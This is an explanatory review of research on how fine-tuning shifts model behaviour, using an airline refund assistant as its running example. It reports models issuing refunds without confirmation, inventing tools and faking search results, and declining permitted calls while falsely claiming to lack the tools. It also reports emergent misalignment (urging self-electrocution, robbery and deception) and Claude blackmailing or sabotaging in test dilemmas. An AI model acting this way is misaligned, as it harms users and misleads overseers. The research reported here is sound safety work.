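The near-miss version was also the worst at asking for confirmation in the shop. It made 64 payments, cancellations or refunds without asking, compared with 24 for the filtered version, and its success rate on refunds of delivered orders fell from 86% to 5%. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the near misses taught the model to choose between calling and declining, but made it less likely to ask for the confirmation that some calls require. They trained only once on each dataset, so a repeat might give a smaller difference.

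They also tried training on pairs of right and wrong actions, using three methods that make the wrong action less likely. None did better than additional ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar office tasks or in the shop. No version learned to ask which of two contacts with the same name the user meant, because no training example included that question.

### When a model stops calling altogether

Training can also make a model decline to call tools far too often. The unfiltered public data included about 780 examples with phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". After training on this data, the model answered 374 of the 400 simple requests without a call, and in 255 of those answers it said it had no access to the function it had just received. The same model completed more than 99% of the tasks in the office test, so that test did not reveal the problem.

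The difference seems to lie in when and how the examples showed the model declining to call a tool. The stock refusals looked much the same whatever the request, while each near miss showed a particular tool that didn't fit. The number of examples without a call doesn't explain the difference. About 16% of the unfiltered examples and roughly 14% of the near-miss set opened without one, yet the version trained on the near-miss set made a call on all 400 requests.

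Smaller models can be more sensitive to examples with missing tools. When Kovalenko and Redchych trained Falcon3-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on the set containing these examples, it almost stopped using the shop's tools. It averaged 0.01 calls per task, compared with 6.2 for a version trained without them. It broke none of the safety rules, but it completed only 17% of the tasks, presumably mostly ones where doing nothing was right. The other version completed 35%.

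### Does training a model to reason make it invent tools?

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, found that reinforcement learning on reasoning made a model much more likely to invent or misuse tools. Their test has two sets of 296 requests. In one set, the user asks for a named tool, such as one that finds restaurant addresses, but the model has no tools. In the other, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A second model marks a reply as a hallucination if the first model uses or invents a tool, or makes up the answer.

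The table gives hallucination rates for versions of Qwen2.5 7B, along with their scores on the tool tasks used for training.

| Version | No tools available | Only an irrelevant tool | Training-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL on tool use, without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL on tool use, with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, then trained to prefer honest replies | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

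Hallucination also rose when Yin and colleagues trained the model only on school mathematics, without tools, so habits memorised from the tool tasks cannot fully explain the problem.

The researchers conclude that reasoning itself, more than RL, accounts for the increase in hallucination. But the version that reasoned also learned the training tasks much better, scoring 0.45 to the other version's 0.28, so some of the extra hallucination may come from how much training changed the model. Comparing the two versions at the same training score would help separate these explanations.

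Yin and colleagues also compared eight pairs of models from four families, with one reasoning and one non-reasoning model in each pair. Both hallucination rates were higher with reasoning in every pair, though by very different amounts. With no tools available, the rate rose from 3.4% to 29.4% for Qwen3 4B and from 1.0% to 4.4%, or from 3 replies to 13, for the much larger Kimi K2. The reasoning version of a released model may differ from the ordinary one in other ways.

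#### Damaged representations or missing rewards?

Yin and colleagues propose that reasoning training disturbs how the model represents text about tools. They measured how similar the model's internal states were before and after the mathematics training, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for tool requests.

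An appendix complicates this explanation. After RL on tool tasks, the model's internal states had changed about as much for mathematics as for tool requests, so the change isn't always largest for tool requests. The measurements also can't show that the changes caused the hallucinations, and the researchers acknowledge that they lack a complete causal account.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, offers a simpler explanation. In mathematics training, the model earns a reward for the right number and nothing for declining, so it learns to always answer. The same incentive encourages guessing on ordinary benchmarks. Ravikumar also cites an earlier study in which abstention got worse by 24% on average after reasoning fine-tuning.

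The reward explanation seems more convincing, although Ravikumar didn't test it. It fits what happened with OpenAI's GPT-5, which became much more honest about broken tools after training that rewarded it for admitting it couldn't finish. It also suggests adding RL tasks where declining earns the reward as a remedy.

*The Reasoning Trap* tests only two remedies for hallucination, too few to establish its abstract's claim that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". The training in the table, which taught the model to prefer honest replies, did lower the task score. The other remedy, an instruction not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide, lowered the two rates by less than 3 points.

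#### Results from other models

In some newer tests, reasoning reduces tool errors. When Ouajdi and colleagues turned thinking on in the untuned Qwen3.5 models, the share of calls to invented tools fell from 18% to 3% in the smaller model and from 17% to 0.08% in the larger one. The right tools were available in these tests, so the results don't contradict the earlier ones. Thinking may help a model choose from a list of tools without helping it recognise when none of them fits.

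RL on tool use doesn't always increase invention either. *ToolRLA* (2026) reports that its agent's invented calls fell from about 8% to under 1% after RL. But the software also listed the valid tool names at every step and returned an error for any other name. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples showed the model recovering from such an error, so we can't attribute the whole drop to RL.

*HalluWorld* (2026), a hallucination benchmark that doesn't test tool calls, found that reasoning had little effect overall. GPT-5.5 hallucinated 4.8% of the time both without reasoning and at its high reasoning setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at its maximum setting. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether fully trained reasoning models hallucinate more. Training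 that combines supervised fine-tuning with RL can reduce hallucination, while either method alone tends to increase it.

A company that trains a small model with RL that rewards only correct answers should therefore expect this problem. The evidence is much weaker for a leading model that has also been trained to recognize when to decline.

### When the output format blocks the call

A required output format can also stop a model from calling tools. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) investigated a business assistant that stopped searching for information whenever its replies had to be in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. They tested six open-weight models on tasks that required a search, and all six called a tool every time without the format requirement and never with it. GPT-5.4-mini, the only closed model tested, still called tools when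 JSON was required.

Li and colleagues traced the cause to the software that runs the model. To guarantee valid JSON, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero. A Qwen model's tool call starts with a tag in angle brackets, which can't begin a JSON reply, so the model can't start the call. They traced this only in one serving program and for Qwen's call format. The other models may have the same problem, but the tracing doesn't prove it.

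Fine-tuning did not change the call rate, which stayed at 0% for all four tuned variants, trained on between 200 and 6,000 examples. Training can make a tool call more likely, but the software then sets the call's probability to zero. A setting that was supposed to force a tool call also had no effect.

The replies could still look complete. One model filled in a company's background with "Simulated Web Search Results", and some replies had a field marking a search as necessary although none had been run. The airline equivalent would be a neatly formatted booking status that the model had made up.

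Li and colleagues solved the problem by running the model twice, first with tools available and no required format, then with the tool results and a requirement to reply in JSON. The call rate returned to 100%, but the process took more time and tokens. A developer whose model never calls its tools should therefore try the same requests without the format requirement before fine-tuning.

### What to put in the training and test sets

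A training set should repeat the same request, such as a passenger's "Please refund my seat fee," with different tools available, so that the model has to check whether a tool fits.

| What the assistant has | Right response |
|---|---|
| A tool that refunds seat fees | Ask the passenger to confirm the amount, then call the tool |
| A tool that refunds only whole tickets | Explain that it can't refund the fee, and pass the request to a person |
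| Only a flight-status tool | The same |
| A seat-fee tool, but two bookings in the passenger's name | Ask which booking |
| A seat-fee tool, and a policy that rules out this refund | Explain the policy without calling the tool |

The second row is a near miss, and the third row lacks the necessary tool. The airline needs both kinds of example, because in the office experiments training a model on one didn't teach it to handle the other. Near misses made up about 7% of the training set that worked in those experiments. That is a reasonable starting point, but nobody has shown that it's the best share.

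The test set should include tools that the model didn't train on. In the office, the fine-tuned models almost always asked before an irreversible action, but in the shop they often didn't. The habit seems to have depended partly on the names of the office tools. Kovalenko and Redchych renamed the tools in a third of the office examples and described each tool's effects, but unconfirmed actions in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance.

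Scoring each kind of case separately is also important. In this invented example, the airline tests two models on 100 messages of each kind and gets these results.

| Right responses out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fits and no confirmation is necessary | 97 | 94 |
| Near miss | 45 | 88 |
| Necessary tool absent | 90 | 91 |
| Confirmation necessary before the call | 92 | 60 |
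| Average | 81 | 83 |

Model A would score higher on a test with only the first kind of message, while Model B scores slightly higher on average. If all the errors in the fourth row are refunds without confirmation, Model B makes 40 of them and Model A makes 8. Model A is therefore the better choice if the airline relies on the model to ask before issuing a refund. If the airline's own software holds every refund until the passenger confirms, Model B is better because it is much less likely to use the wrong tool.

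## What else changes when a model is trained on a narrow task?

The airline would probably notice if its fine-tuned assistant stopped asking passengers to confirm refunds, because refunds are part of the job. It could easily miss problems outside that job, such as weaker general knowledge, overconfidence or harmful advice on a subject that never came up in training, because a test of the trained task would not catch them.

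### Skills outside the task

In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented writers. Its accuracy on reworded questions about the writers rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but its scores on four general tests fell by an average of 9.6 points. On one of them, MMLU, an exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, it lost 19.6 points.

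Some of the loss may be a change in style. On an instruction-following test, the model's average reply shrank from 1,721 characters to 572, so it may have missed length and format requirements that it was still able to meet.

The researchers' remedy, called FINCH, adjusts the learning rate to the current loss:

learning rate = base rate ÷ √(recent average loss), up to a fixed maximum

FINCH takes larger training steps as the loss falls, and a drop in loss from 4 to 1 doubles their size. Loss is usually highest early in training, so FINCH starts with small steps. The idea comes from a proof that, under certain assumptions, the harm one small step can do to old skills is at most proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the loss. The actual harm may be smaller, and the proof covers a simpler training algorithm than the one used in the experiments.

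The table gives changes in points from the original model. A higher Brier score is worse.

| Method | Author questions right | Four general tests, average | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | −16.4 | −4.3 | +14.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | −2.6 | +3.3 | +9.1 |

Across two models and three tasks, FINCH cut the summed average loss on the general tests by 93%, from 61.9 points to 3.9. A constant low learning rate did nearly as well, at 4.9 points, but Qwen then got only 65.8% of the author questions right. FINCH's main advantage over the low rate is therefore that the model learns more while forgetting about the same amount. In these sums, gains on one test can cancel losses on another.

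### What the truthfulness tests measure

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds. In the multiple-choice version used here, the model has to choose the true answer over popular false ones.

A 13.9-point drop is a good reason for concern, but it doesn't show how much more often the model will hallucinate in use. The test covers common misconceptions, while a refund assistant is more likely to invent an obscure rule. The questions have also been public for years, so a model may have memorised some of the answers before fine-tuning.

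HaluEval, in which a model picks the hallucinated answer from a pair, sometimes gives results that conflict with TruthfulQA's. When Prashant and colleagues trained the same model on chemistry questions, one method raised its TruthfulQA score by 2.2 points but lowered its HaluEval score by 7.6. A developer would learn more from checking each claim in the model's open-ended answers in its own field.

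### Confidence after fine-tuning

To measure calibration, the researchers had the model state its confidence in each TruthfulQA answer. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. The table shows the Brier score multiplied by 100.

Fine-tuning made the Brier score worse with all three methods, though least with FINCH. But the Brier score also rises when a model gets more answers wrong. If a model always stated 90% confidence, losing 13.9 points of accuracy would add 11.1 points to its score, and losing 2.6 would add 2.1. On this rough estimate, lost accuracy explains most of the rise after standard fine-tuning but little of the rise after FINCH. FINCH may therefore preserve accuracy without making the stated confidence more reliable. After chemistry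 training, the Brier score rose more with FINCH (2.6 points) than with standard fine-tuning (1.4 points).

A company that uses stated confidence to decide which replies a person should review would need to check its cut-off again after fine-tuning.

### Does LoRA forget less?

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. It found that models trained with LoRA learned less of the new task but kept more of their earlier abilities. The newer experiments on Qwen only partly support this result.

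| Task | Task score, standard | Task score, LoRA | General tests, standard | General tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 62.5 | 51.7 | −10.9 | −2.1 |
| Facts about invented authors | 83.5 | 82.3 | −9.6 | −7.4 |
| Instructions in Galician | 89.0 | 90.5 | −14.3 | −13.4 |

On chemistry, LoRA learned less and forgot less than standard fine-tuning. On the other two tasks, it learned about as much and forgot nearly as much. This fits the earlier finding that models forget more when they learn more. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LoRA, because Prashant and colleagues chose each model version by its task score alone and tried only fairly high learning rates for LoRA.

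### Harmful answers from insecure code

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects it wasn't trained on. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the user wasn't told about. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions that had nothing to do with programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that these included telling users to electrocute themselves and suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means harmful or deceptive conduct that the developer did not want.

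The apparent intent behind the code seems to matter. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational.

The rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

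Fine-tuning on harmful advice usually causes more misalignment than fine-tuning on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice with 168 prompts on other subjects, and 27–35% of their answers were misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Its honesty score on MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

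### Why does the harm spread?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which responds mostly to toxic speech by immoral characters, was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. In their account, making a malicious character more likely helps the model predict bad car advice, but that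 character also gives bad advice on other subjects.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead proposes that narrow fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that started out better aligned tended to degrade more. But Wang and colleagues saw about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, even though it had less to wear away. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) mentions another explanation, based on overlapping features in the network. This resembles the interference between similar facts in the Milan example.

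The persona explanation has the best evidence so far, because changing the feature directly also changed the behaviour, but it may be incomplete. Domingues and colleagues note that each explanation rests on different models, data and training methods, so they are hard to test against each other.

### How often does it happen?

Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both of their training runs. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the trained skill.

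Truthfulness was easier to damage than alignment. TruthfulQA scores fell significantly in 13 runs, while models became misaligned in seven. Training on reckless medical advice had a worse effect than training on insecure code. It made all 12 models in a second experiment misaligned, and stopping training early could not prevent this without losing much of the trained skill. However, some test questions concerned safety and harm, which are close to the subject of that training.

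Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured eight behaviours, including hallucination, on subjects outside the training data. Their score expresses each increase as a share of the largest possible one:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets, with changes in refusals and capability in percentage points.

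| Model | All eight behaviours | Hallucination | Deception | Refusals | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.730 | 0.641 | −6.3 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.406 | 0.446 | −4.1 | −1.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.271 | 0.583 | +3.8 | −5.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.001 | 0.425 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

Gemma 4 has a low overall score and almost no extra hallucination, yet its deception rose considerably. Ministral also lost some capability, so part of its extra hallucination may come from a lack of knowledge. The two newest models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, changed least, but Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture and LoRA changed less of it, so its result doesn't show that new models are unaffected.

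Model size didn't predict the shifts in this comparison, perhaps because most of the training sets were more harmful than insecure code. The eight models have at most 70 billion parameters, and after training on insecure code alone they gave almost no misaligned answers to the original eight questions. This agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's results for smaller models.

#### What about ordinary business data?

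Most business data is very different from these training sets. Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models barely changed. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad.

Training on harmless data can also lead to some misaligned answers. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that a model trained on aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent replies, or 5.9%. An earlier study found 4.0% after training on misaligned code. The cause could be a harmful persona, weakened safety training or a general loss of ability, and the experiment doesn't show which.

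The most worrying case for the airline would be a set of old replies in which staff often misled customers, for example by denying refunds they were owed. None of these experiments tested such a mixture, but removing the misleading replies before training would be sensible.

Repairing a misaligned model may be quick. Wang and colleagues restored GPT-4o almost completely with fewer than 150 examples of secure code. However, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that a similarly quick repair depended on answer length. Their good financial advice was much longer than the bad advice, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They tested only one model, with 14 billion parameters.

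### Weaker refusals

A model can become misaligned without becoming more willing to help with dangerous requests. Rao and colleagues found that their model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but they saw no strong effect when they tested it on harmful requests.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model more likely to give harmful responses. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier finding that it raised the rate of such responses by 6.51% in models with a standard architecture. A developer therefore needs to test a fine-tuned model on requests it should refuse as well as on ordinary questions outside its task.

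### Narrow training that carried over

Broad effects can be useful too. In the Anthropic study *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of example.

| Training examples | Tokens | Harmful actions in the test |
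|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of a broader automated audit. Training on advice improved both, even though the advice came in ordinary chats and the test required the model to use tools.

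The choice of situation doesn't explain all of this improvement. Before training, Claude had rewritten each advice reply to follow Anthropic's written principles, called a constitution. Without that step, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that such documents can determine which values a model learns from the same fine-tuning examples.

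Models also learned about the constitution with less hallucination from documents than from chat examples containing the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that chat examples full of unfamiliar facts may teach the model that the assistant makes things up. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning a model on claims it doesn't already know encourages guessing.

The airline might therefore try training the model on examples that explain why a refund isn't available instead of just refusing it. But Anthropic's tests are mainly about ethical conduct, so they don't show that such examples would make the model invent fewer refund rules.

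### Traces inside the model

Narrow fine-tuning can also affect a model's internal activity on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on 10,000 ordinary texts before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens and converted it into related words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". Adding more of this difference to a model's internal activity while it generated text made its output resemble the training data.

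They gave these clues to GPT-5, which could also ask each model up to five questions. GPT-5 worked out the broad aim of the training for 30 of 33 models (91%). Without the clues, it did so for 39% of models, even with up to 50 questions.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. In one experiment, removing them made all three models worse at predicting their training data and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in one ordinary text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, though one model then learned the new facts less well. Broad chat training left few or no traces, while more realistic training on a single field left partial traces.

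A developer who has the weights could use this method to check how far the effects of training have spread beyond the task. If the airline's message sorter showed strong traces of "refund" and "luggage" while processing recipes, the training data would probably need more variety. A company could also check a supplier's model for training that the supplier hadn't mentioned.

The toxic persona feature might give an earlier warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that it became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before their tests detected any misaligned answers. Neither check can prove that a model is safe. Minder and colleagues caution that mixing in ordinary text may remove the visible traces while leaving other problems.
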